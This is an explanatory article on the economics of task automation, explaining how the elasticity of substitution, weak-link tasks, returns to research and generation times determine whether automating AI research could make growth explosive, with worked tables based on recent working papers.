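# The pace of task automation and AI-driven economic growth

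## Tasks, automation and the growth question

Automation means giving machines work that people used to do. It has gone on for centuries, and economists count it among the sources of rising income. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to part of the work of research, including the research that improves AI. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, growth could become self-reinforcing.

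Two working papers set out the main positions on whether automation will lead to *explosive growth*, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising until, in the model, output becomes infinite in finite time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show how automating research could produce it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect a much slower acceleration, because people will still do tasks that are essential to production and that machines do badly. The positions are closer than they look, because both models allow explosive growth and in both much depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do.

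### Production as a list of tasks

These models all build on *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), in which Joseph Zeira studied innovations that save labour but require more capital. In the models that followed, making anything requires many tasks. A person or a machine can do each one, and automation moves a task from a person to a machine.

A task here is broader than an entry in a job description. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which they treat as the same task whether it is done by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. Only the procedure has changed. They also treat apparently new work, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, as a new procedure for something people always had to do. This definition is partly a convenience, because in a model where production needs every task, adding tasks can easily lower output, which would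 be an odd way to represent invention.

The *automated share*, f, is the fraction of tasks in a sector that machines perform. It can count all machines, tractors and spreadsheets included, or AI only, and the two figures can lie far apart. The *automation rate* is the percentage of the tasks still done by people that machines take over in a year:

automation rate = (rise in f over the year) ÷ (1 − f)

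If machines do 60% of the tasks in a sector one year and 62% the next, they have taken over 2 of the 40 percentage points that were left, so the automation rate is 5%. The same two-point rise from 90% would be a rate of 20%. At a steady 5% a year, the share of tasks left to humans halves about every 14 years but never reaches zero.

### When one task becomes unlimited

How much automation raises output depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution between tasks*, σ.

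Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices at enormous speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. So take a project with two equally important tasks, calculating (A) and deciding what to calculate (B). Its output Y is

Y = [½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

and when σ is exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of A × B. Both tasks start at 1, so output starts at 1. Now a machine takes over the calculating and A grows, while B stays at 1.

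| σ | Output when A = 10 | Output when A = 100 | Output as A grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | no ceiling |

The σ = 0.5 row is the easiest to check by hand, because the formula reduces to 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B). As A grows, 1/A approaches zero and output approaches twice B. Unlimited calculation therefore doubles the project's output, and only more deciding can raise it further. At σ = 1 the project still needs some deciding, but enough calculation can make up for however little there is.

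The table leaves out what happens to the people who used to calculate. If all of them can move to deciding, B doubles and so does every ceiling. At σ = 0.3, for example, output can reach 2.69 instead of 1.35. Output still has a ceiling, but any estimate of the gains from AI will be sensitive to whether these people can move.

Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly, like B, *weak links*. They limit total output when σ is below 1. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts, the name refers to the cheap rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. William Baumol described a related effect, "cost disease", in 1967: sectors that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to lose share of the economy to sectors that improve slowly.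 Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) conclude from this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve.

Jones and Tonetti use computers as evidence that σ is below 1. A chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing substituted easily for everything else, the share of income that goes to computers should have soared. In the US private business sector, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years, then fell to about 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it while using vastly more, as expected when σ is below 1. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in general also suggest a σ below 1, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline. All of this evidence concerns the production of goods and services. Research may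 have a different σ, which matters more for the feedback of AI on AI.

### Ideas, people and machines

Adding more machines of the same kind cannot keep incomes growing forever. A farmer gains a lot from the first tractor, less from the second and almost nothing from the fifth. But every farmer can use a better tractor design at the same time. Growth economists therefore attribute the long-run rise in income per person to ideas, which include designs, methods and software.

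Ideas also get harder to find. Once researchers have made the easy improvements to a technology, each further improvement of the same percentage takes more work. A fixed number of equally able researchers would therefore produce slower and slower growth, and research effort must keep increasing to hold growth steady.

When all researchers are human, a larger economy does little to increase research effort. Higher output does not lead people to have more children (richer countries generally have fewer), and a country can move only so many of its people into research. But a company with more revenue can buy more chips, so once AI can do some research tasks, the economy can produce part of its own research workforce.

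*AI labour*, C, is the work AI can supply: computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' plain-language account of their model, cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Together, these imply that AI labour grows roughly tenfold each year. This figure is generous, because savings in training a model may not carry over fully to running it, but even a much lower figure would far exceed the growth of the human workforce.

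Two feedback loops follow. In the *technological feedback loop*, better technology in one research field speeds up research in the same field or another. For example, better algorithms give chip designers more capable AI assistants, the designers produce better chips, and the chips let software researchers run more experiments. In the *economic feedback loop*, higher output pays for more machines and research, which raise output again. A weak form of this loop has always existed, since a richer economy saves more and builds more factories, but diminishing returns to capital limit it. Davidson and colleagues ask what changes if AI can do 20% of the tasks that workers used to do in every sector, including research. Extra investment then buys AI that does the work of additional workers, which raises output directly and speeds up the search for better technology. In the model, growth explodes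 once the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

Opinions differ on which loop matters more. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the theory, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines, while automating research would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone. Forethought, the research organisation where Tom Davidson works, gives odds for three separate loops in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It puts about 50% on better software alone being enough to sustain accelerating AI progress, a case known as a *software intelligence explosion*. It gives about 65% for better chip designs and about 80% for the production of more chips. These estimates assume that AI research has already been automated, and they concern AI progress, which is narrower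 than GDP.

### Capability, adoption and output

News about AI mostly concerns *capability*, whether a system can do a task at all. *Adoption*, when firms hand the task over to AI, can come years later, and a rise in output can come years after that.

Suppose a person drafts a certain contract for $100 and an AI system can draft an equally good one for $300. No firm uses the system. When its cost falls to $100, firms become indifferent and begin to switch, but nobody is better off because the contract still costs the same. The gain comes as the system's cost drops to $50 and then to $5, while the lawyer's would have stayed near $100. Jones and Tonetti prove a general version of this result. When automation proceeds smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the benefit comes from having moved the task from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The result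 depends on that smoothness, because an AI system that could already do a $100 task for $5 when it arrived would make productivity jump immediately.

The comparison with wages also explains why the same machine can spread in one place and go unused in another. Zeira found that labour-saving innovations that need a lot of capital are profitable only in high-productivity countries, where labour is expensive.

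Automating a task is also different from automating a job, because a job is a bundle of tasks. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are more radiologists today, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and when machines speed up one part of a job, the other parts can become more valuable.

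### Two per cent a year

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, which doubles income every 35 years. In that time the country adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these also automated parts of research, through better instruments and faster calculation, so a mild version of the technological feedback loop already existed. Charles Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, observes that apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate.

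This makes 2% the natural benchmark. An economy at the technological frontier grew at that rate through successive waves of automation, so AI's ability to automate many tasks is not by itself a reason to expect faster growth. The steady growth also conflicts with the early theory. Zeira's model in its simplest form has σ = 1, and as Aghion, Jones and Jones pointed out, it implies that growth and capital's share of income should both rise as automation spreads. Both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Weak links could explain this stability. When σ is below 1, automating new tasks raises capital's share while cheaper machines on already automated tasks lower it, and the two effects can roughly cancel.

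The benchmark is itself ambiguous. Jones raises the possibility that the great inventions kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might be the next one needed just to stay at 2%. No earlier wave automated most of research, so the historical record provides little evidence about an economy in which machines do nearly all of it. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate.

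In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over twenty years, that would add a little under 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, which is a large gain but far from explosive. For AI to produce more than a one-time increase in GDP, the feedback loops have to continue.

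### A race against the remainder

The loops could stop if extra AI labour adds less and less to output, as it does in the two-task example. AI labour does task A and people do task B, with σ = 0.5. At the start, 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.5%. When A has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.09%, and when it has grown a hundredfold, 0.01%. This percentage is *AI's weight*, η, the rise in a sector's total effective labour when AI labour rises by 1%. With σ below 1 and a fixed set of automated tasks, η falls towards zero as AI labour becomes plentiful relative to human labour, and both loops weaken as a result. With σ = 1, η would stay at 0.5% however much AI labour grew.

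Further automation counters this by raising the ceiling on output. Suppose B consists of smaller tasks, machines take over half of them, and people concentrate on the rest. The ceiling then rises from 2 to 8. It doubles because half as many tasks hold production back, and doubles again because each of them gets twice the human effort. Output can grow until it nears the new ceiling, and machines must then take over more tasks for growth to continue.

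Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, gives a similar list for research. How far AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Of these, AI productivity is the one clearly growing fast. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but find that they do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti model automation that speeds up as new ideas arrive, and still find that weak links hold growth back for decades. Much of the dispute is therefore about what percentage of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year, in both research and production, and whether that rate is high enough to keep η from collapsing while AI labour multiplies.

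## Theory: how much automation would make growth explosive

Davidson and colleagues first work out their model without weak links by setting σ at 1, so AI labour keeps adding to output however plentiful it becomes. This assumption favours explosive growth, and it also simplifies the model enough that a short sum gives the required amount of automation.

### From one equation to a feedback loop

The starting point is a single technology, software (S), that improves itself:

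dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves. Dividing by S gives its growth rate, S^(−β). As software gets better, this rate falls if β is positive, stays constant if β is zero, and rises if β is negative. In the last case, S becomes infinite at a finite date. In the table below, S always starts at 1, and one unit of time is how long software would take to grow about 2.7-fold if it kept growing at its starting rate.

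| Time | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

Two opposing forces determine β. Ideas get harder to find, which raises it, and better software does more of the research, which lowers it. To separate them, let R be research effort:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−b)

Now b measures only how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do all the research, each doubling of cumulative effort doubles software 1/b times, so 1/b is the *returns to research*, r_S. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f_S of the tasks in software research, while hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. With σ at 1, research effort rises in proportion to S^f_S, and β becomes b − f_S. Growth explodes if f_S > b, or equivalently if r_S × f_S > 1.

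If a field has an r of exactly 1, β only falls to zero even when AI does all of the field's research, and software grows steadily. Any help from outside the field then makes its growth explosive.

### The explosion condition

That help can come from chip research, through the technological feedback loop, or from higher output, through the economic one. Davidson and colleagues combine both loops in one condition. Growth is explosive when

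f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1−α) > 1

The subscripts stand for production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H, for hardware) and general research (A), which improves technology in the rest of the economy. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's is 1 − α. Of the tasks that workers used to do in each sector, f is the fraction that AI now does. Because σ is 1, f is also AI's weight, η, so 1% more AI labour raises the sector's effective labour by f%.

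The sum can be understood by tracing the effects of a 1% increase in AI labour through the economy. The increase raises software research effort by f_S%, which eventually makes software r_S f_S% more efficient. It also raises chip research effort by f_H%, so each dollar eventually buys r_H f_H% more computing. Both gains add further to AI labour.

The other two terms work by raising output. In production, output at first rises by less than f_Y%, because labour accounts for only part of production. But some of the extra output goes into ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, and once firms have built it, output is up by the full f_Y% and spending on computing can rise by the same percentage. General research raises the economy's productivity by r_A f_A%, and dividing by labour's share adds the effect of the ordinary capital that follows.

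If the original 1% leads to a further gain of more than 1%, each round is larger than the last. This can happen through the combined feedback from several sectors, even if no single sector's feedback is strong enough. Suppose r_S is 1 and r_H is 5, and AI does 60% of software research, 10% of chip research and nothing else. Software contributes 0.6 and chips 0.5, both below the threshold of 1, but their sum is 1.1, so growth explodes.

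### Putting numbers in

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32, with a labour share of 0.6. With these values, doubling all the research ever done would double software efficiency, make chips 32 times better (five doublings) and raise general productivity by about 25%. The four weights in the condition are 1 for production, 1 for software research, 5 for chip research and 0.32 ÷ 0.6 = 0.53 for general research.

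| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum when AI does a fraction f | Automation needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 × f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 × f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | about 100% |
| Production only | 1 × f | about 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 × f | impossible |

The last two rows fit Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that fully automating production would transform growth by itself, while automating research might not. They also show that the effect on growth depends heavily on which research AI automates.

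Chip research counts five times as much as software research because its r is 5 and software's is 1. Progress in chips has depended on rapidly growing research effort, but each doubling of effort has produced far more progress than it did in software. When AI does 13% of tasks everywhere, chip research accounts for two-thirds of the sum. In their plain-language account, Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much as automating one in the production of goods. With the values above, it does five times as much as automating a task in goods production and about nine times as much as automating one in general research.

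Automation below the threshold also raises growth, slowly at first and then steeply. At 8% automation everywhere, the sum is 0.6, so a 1% rise in AI labour leads to further rises of 0.6%, 0.36% and so on, for a total approaching 2.5%. At 12%, the sum is 0.9 and the total is about 10%. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8% automation would double the economy's steady growth rate. On this account, an economy could still look quite ordinary when automation was more than halfway to the threshold.

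### Why the threshold gives no date

An economy just past the threshold may also look ordinary for a long time. In the one-equation model, the time left before S becomes infinite is

1 ÷ (−β × current growth rate)

Suppose software is improving 2.5-fold a year. S becomes infinite in less than three years if β is −0.4, in about 22 years if β is −0.05, and in about 110 years if β is −0.01. All three cases are explosive, but the growth rate takes half of the remaining time to double, so in the last case more than fifty years would pass before software was improving at twice its original rate. The full model has a similarly wide range of timings. One of Davidson and colleagues' simulations reaches a singularity within six years, but they expect that, close to the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge.

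The date of the explosion is even less certain if progress is partly random. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as arriving at random, and more often as software gets better. The threshold is the same, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. Even if an observer knew every parameter, their uncertainty about the time remaining would never shrink as a proportion of that time as the explosion approached. If they didn't know how far above the threshold the process was, and it might be barely above, the average wait would be infinite, even though the explosion was certain to happen.

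The condition also doesn't guarantee that growth stays on the same path. Li and colleagues note that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an explosive curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth had been accelerating. By Forethought's rough figures, the doubling to 400 million took 1,100 years and the doubling to 6.4 billion took 40. But the feedback loop, in which more people produced more food and more food supported more people, broke down once richer families chose to have fewer children. The feedback loop between AI and output could also weaken, for instance if σ is below 1.

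### Where the returns to research come from

The software value, r_S = 1, comes mainly from chess engines and computer vision. Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch of 0.8 for computer chess and about 1.4 for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Epoch also estimates 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed limits, and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. An average near 1 is reasonable, but these programs are very different from the language models now expected to do the research, and the estimates fall on both sides of the critical value.

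Newer work uses data on language models and the laboratories that build them. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that r can be measured as one growth rate divided by another: the growth of software efficiency over the growth of research effort. They collect several estimates of the first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds one that pools four sources, and cites a figure for OpenAI's staff, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If staff alone stands for research effort, the division gives these values:

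| Measure of software progress | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5× | 0.5 |
| Pooled estimate | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Initial training, frontier models | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3× | 1.3 |
| All software improvements together | 10× | 2.7 |

The answer depends heavily on what counts as better software. For AI labour, the most relevant measure is how much computing a trained model needs to do a given piece of work. Tadepalli's main estimate measures this by tracking the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and it would give an r of about 1.4. But it is based on a few open models over a short period, so he combines it with measures of training efficiency.

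The denominator is no easier to estimate, because staff is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing that laboratories use for experiments and for running AI on research work, weighting each input by its cost. If computing makes up half of research spending and has grown as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which doubles every seven months, then research effort has grown about 2.8-fold a year. The pooled estimate then implies an r of 0.9, below 1 rather than above it.

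The growth of computing creates another problem, which probably makes existing estimates too high. Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software and computing improved together, so some of what looks like better software may really be a benefit of larger machines. The difference between small and frontier models in the table is consistent with that. Those gains would not be available in a software intelligence explosion, which would have to run on existing hardware. AI researchers might find ways around a shortage of computing, such as learning more from small experiments, but the historical data cannot show how well that would work.

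All the estimates of r describe human researchers, and r might be different for AI researchers. In the fuller models r equals λ/b, where λ measures how much faster a field advances when more researchers work on it at once. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below, because people duplicate one another's work. A million copies of one AI model might duplicate more, since they would tend to have the same ideas, or less, if they shared every result immediately. Chan and colleagues' central values, as Li and colleagues report them, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for b, which gives an r of about 1.39. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which would be unusual for human teams. With a λ of 1 and the same b, r would be 0.99.

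Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends heavily on r_S. If r_S is 2, AI has to do only half of software research to cause one, but if r_S is 0.5, automating the whole field is not enough. The 13% threshold is much less sensitive to r_S, rising to 14% when r_S is 0.5 and falling to 12% when r_S is 2, because chip research dominates the sum.

The 13% threshold is much more sensitive to r_H, which gets less attention. Forethought also starts from about 5 for chips, but that figure reflects all the inputs to chip research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, r_H is about 3. Forethought then doubles it, since better chips also allow more capable models, and lowers it again because the easy improvements are gone and current chip technology may be nearing physical limits. It ends up "comfortably above 1". With an r_H of 3, the threshold is 18%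 for automation everywhere and 33% for chip research alone. With an r_H of 1, the thresholds are 28% and about 100%. The thresholds for the whole economy are still modest, but noticeably higher than 13%.

### How long one trip around the loop takes

All the equations so far assume that improvements feed back into research instantly. Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much of the tendency towards infinity comes from this assumption. In reality, an AI system helps to build a successor, which must be trained or have its chips manufactured before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

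If a technology, A, improves continuously at a rate of A² per year from a starting level of 1, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the same improvement instead arrives once a year, when a new system replaces the old one, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. A then grows faster than any exponential but is still finite after every replacement. It could become infinite by some date only if infinitely many replacements happened before then.

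Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time if each is sufficiently shorter than the last. If the first takes a year, the next half a year, the next a quarter and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the rounds still shrink towards nothing, but their total length has no limit, so there is no explosion to infinity. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an unlimited one. The individual improvements can become tiny. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough, but even enormous gains don't produce an asymptote if every round takes the same time.

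Ord's example of a loop that does shorten comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. This works in theory because everything in the loop speeds up together. Ord doubts that this could continue, since each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. Software that organises how a model uses its tools can be revised in seconds, but repeated revisions soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same, and improving the initial training takes months.

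Li and colleagues reach the same result in a different model, in which research responds to the level of software some fixed time earlier. Any delay, however short, prevents the level of software from becoming infinite in a finite time. Growth is still extremely fast. With an r of 1.39, the total number of tenfold improvements eventually rises by about 39% during each delay.

Davidson and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply by early October 2026, although Ord thanks Tom Davidson for discussing the paper with him. Daniel Eth and Davidson had already given part of an answer in 2025. As Ord notes, they considered how AI might keep shortening its own training, which would shrink the generation time as the argument requires. They did not suggest that this could go on indefinitely. Economists who use these models generally don't expect infinite output either. Chan and colleagues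 treat infinite progress as the point where their model breaks down, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes it literally.

The two sides therefore disagree less about whether growth becomes infinite than about how it accelerates beforehand. The sequence Ord considers most plausible begins with steady growth at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time reaches its minimum, progress is steady again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. The explosion condition can describe the accelerating phase well, but it does not determine how long that phase lasts. Ord does not find this sequence reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

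Ord's argument also limits what a measured r can establish. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on returns and generation times at every stage of that growth, while any measurement covers only part of the past. Ord considers returns above 1 limited evidence for an explosion, and he recommends that laboratories also report their generation times.

Generation time matters most in chip research, which does much to lower the threshold to 13%. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, and even smaller changes have to pass through factories. If each round of research doubled performance but took at least two years, chips would improve by at most 41% a year, while software that doubled in performance every three months would improve sixteenfold in a year.

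## Theory: how fast automation must advance when every task is essential

The 13% threshold applies only when σ is 1. When σ is below 1, AI's weight, η, shrinks as AI labour becomes plentiful, even if AI keeps doing the same fraction of tasks. The explosion condition still applies with η in place of f in every term, but passing the threshold once is no longer enough, because AI has to keep taking over tasks just to stop η from falling.

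### Steady growth from steady automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, the economy can settle into steady growth.

To see why, suppose machines become so plentiful that only the tasks people still do limit output. Output per person then has a ceiling proportional to

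(1 ÷ (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

where f counts machines of every kind. Each time machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, the ceiling rises 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3 and fourfold if σ is 0.5. A constant automation rate produces these halvings at regular intervals, so the ceiling grows at a constant rate. Output grows with it, as long as people keep investing in machines.

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's worked example, capital's share of income starts at zero and settles at about a third. People still earn around two-thirds of all income while doing a vanishing share of the tasks, because those tasks are scarce and essential. As the economy grows steadily, already automated sectors keep shrinking as a share of GDP, as Baumol described, while newly automated sectors take their place.

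The ceiling also gives a rough conversion between growth and automation. The table assumes that people get no better at individual tasks.

| Yearly growth in output per person | Automation rate needed, σ = 0.3 | Automation rate needed, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 13% | 8% | 6% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% |

A blog post, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Charles Jones considers, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. At σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks each year for the blog post's forecast and about 8% for Jones's, so this large disagreement about growth corresponds to only a twofold difference in the pace of automation.

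Output can become infinite only if the ceiling does too, which happens only when f reaches 100%. Explosive growth in the strict sense therefore requires machines to take over every task by the date of the explosion, unless people's productivity also becomes infinite. A constant automation rate never brings f to 100%, but one that keeps rising can. Aghion, Jones and Jones saw that the outcome depends on how quickly automation spreads relative to how quickly machines become more abundant, and they thought economists knew too little about how automation happens to say which would be faster.

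### What unlimited help with some tasks is worth

Jones and Tonetti calculate what an economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at a fixed set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, GDP rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula for output adds up one term for each task. With σ below 1, a term shrinks as its task becomes more plentiful, so its size measures how much the task holds output back. In a competitive market, each term's share of the total equals the task's share of costs. If productivity in the chosen tasks becomes unlimited, their terms shrink to zero. Since those tasks made up a share s of costs, 1 − s of the original total remains to determine output.

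| Tasks with unlimited productivity | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but the last 5% | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited software would make the economy about 2% richer. The cognitive work in the table is half of all labour, and labour earns two-thirds of GDP. Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited cognitive work would make the economy about 18% richer at σ = 0.3 (the formula gives slightly more). More capable AI would not raise these figures, since its productivity at the chosen tasks is already infinite. They rise only if the list of tasks gets longer or σ gets higher.

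The assumption that nothing else changed is a strong one, because it means that the accountants and programmers whose work AI takes over contribute nothing afterwards. If they could all move to the remaining human tasks, and were as good at them as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. The calculation also leaves out any effect on research. It gives the one-time gain from perfecting part of today's task list, and doesn't show how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated.

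### Keeping AI's weight from falling

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) notes that in Davidson and colleagues' model, growth can explode despite weak links only if automation advances fast enough. The required pace can be stated exactly and derived in a few lines.

Take one sector and let f count AI only. Spread AI labour, C, evenly over the tasks AI does, and human labour, L, evenly over the rest. Each AI task then gets C/f and each human task gets L/(1 − f). Combining the tasks with an elasticity of σ gives the sector's total effective labour:

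E = [f^(1/σ) × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

AI's weight is the AI term inside the brackets divided by the sum of both terms. If x stands for the number of human tasks per AI task, (1 − f)/f, this simplifies to

η = 1 ÷ (1 + x^(1/σ) × (C/L)^((1−σ)/σ))

More AI labour lowers η by raising C/L, while more automation raises η by lowering x. The two effects cancel when x × (C/L)^(1−σ) stays constant. So η does not fall if x shrinks at least (1 − σ) times as fast as C/L grows, with both measured as continuous rates.

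Aghion, Jones and Jones described the same race with ordinary machines instead of AI labour, and their equation for capital's share of income has the same form. Machines per worker grow by a few per cent a year in an ordinary economy, so automating a per cent or two of the remaining tasks each year can be enough to keep up. AI labour is growing far faster than that, so automation must advance faster too.

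Suppose AI does half the tasks in a sector, C/L is 1 and σ is 0.5. AI's weight is then 50%.

| Doublings of C/L | C/L | η if f stays at 50% | f needed to keep η at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 59% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 85% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 97% |

After ten doublings, if AI still does only half the tasks, another 1% of AI labour raises the sector's effective labour by only about 0.001%, so both feedback loops through that sector have practically stopped. If AI instead does 97% of the tasks by then, the loops are as strong as they were at the start.

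The last few percentage points matter a great deal. After the same ten doublings, an f of 90% would leave η at 7%, while an f of 99% would raise it to 91%. A sector could therefore automate nine-tenths of its work and still see little benefit from more AI, then benefit far more as machines took over most of the remaining tenth. Jones similarly writes that faster growth in the whole economy requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

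If C/L doubles every year, x has to fall by about 29% a year at σ = 0.5 and by 38% at σ = 0.3. The automation rate is roughly f times the fall in x. If f starts at 50%, a 29% fall in x requires an automation rate of only 17%, but if f starts at 97%, the two are nearly equal. The condition therefore becomes harder to meet as AI does more of the tasks.

### At the present growth of AI labour

Doubling every year would be slow by recent standards. AI labour has been growing roughly tenfold a year, about 3.3-fold from more computing and threefold from better software. The human workforce barely grows, so C/L rises at almost the same rate.

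| Yearly growth of C/L | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 38% | 29% | 19% | 7% |
| 3.3-fold (computing stock only) | 56% | 45% | 30% | 11% |
| 10-fold (with better software) | 80% | 68% | 50% | 21% |

The percentages are the yearly falls in x needed to keep η constant. In an economy that starts at the 13% threshold, AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector and its weight is also 13%. If C/L then grows tenfold a year and σ is 0.5, keeping η constant requires AI to do 32% of the tasks after one year, 60% after two and 83% after three. If σ is 0.3, the figures are 43%, 79% and 95%. If C/L only doubles each year and σ is 0.5, AI has ten years to reach 83%.

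If AI stays at 13% of the tasks, one year of tenfold growth reduces its weight to 1.5% at σ = 0.5 and to below 0.1% at σ = 0.3. An economy that had just crossed the threshold would fall well below it within months.

This example's starting point is generous because it assumes that η equals f, which is true only if each AI task gets as much labour as each human task. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, automating another task raises output only if machines are more plentiful on the tasks they already do than people are on theirs, and in that case η is smaller than f. Suppose each AI task gets ten times as much labour as each human task. AI then has to do 60% of the tasks at σ = 0.5, and 97% at σ = 0.3, to reach a weight of 13%. The threshold of 13% of tasks is thus a minimum, and the real one could be several times higher if AI is plentiful and σ is low.

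Tenfold growth, however, probably overstates how fast automation must advance. Much of the computing stock trains new models instead of doing work for customers, and efficiency gains in training may not carry over fully to running a model. The growth of AI labour also depends partly on how fast automation advances. In a competitive market, η equals AI's share of a sector's total spending on human and AI labour. If automation lagged and η collapsed, extra AI labour would be worth very little, companies would have less reason to buy chips, and C/L would grow more slowly. Automation could then catch up somewhat. Missing the condition would therefore be more likely to slow AI investment and growth than to halt them permanently.

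### Where the condition stops helping

Meeting the speed condition keeps η from falling, but an explosion can still happen if η falls somewhat. If η starts at 50% in every sector, it can fall as long as it stays above the 13% threshold. In the example with ten doublings, this requires an f of about 93%, instead of the 97% needed to keep η constant.

Meeting the speed condition is also not enough on its own, because the economy must reach the threshold in the explosion condition. If η holds steady at 5% in every sector, the sum in that condition stays at 0.38, below the threshold. Growth is faster than it would be without AI, but each round of feedback is weaker than the last.

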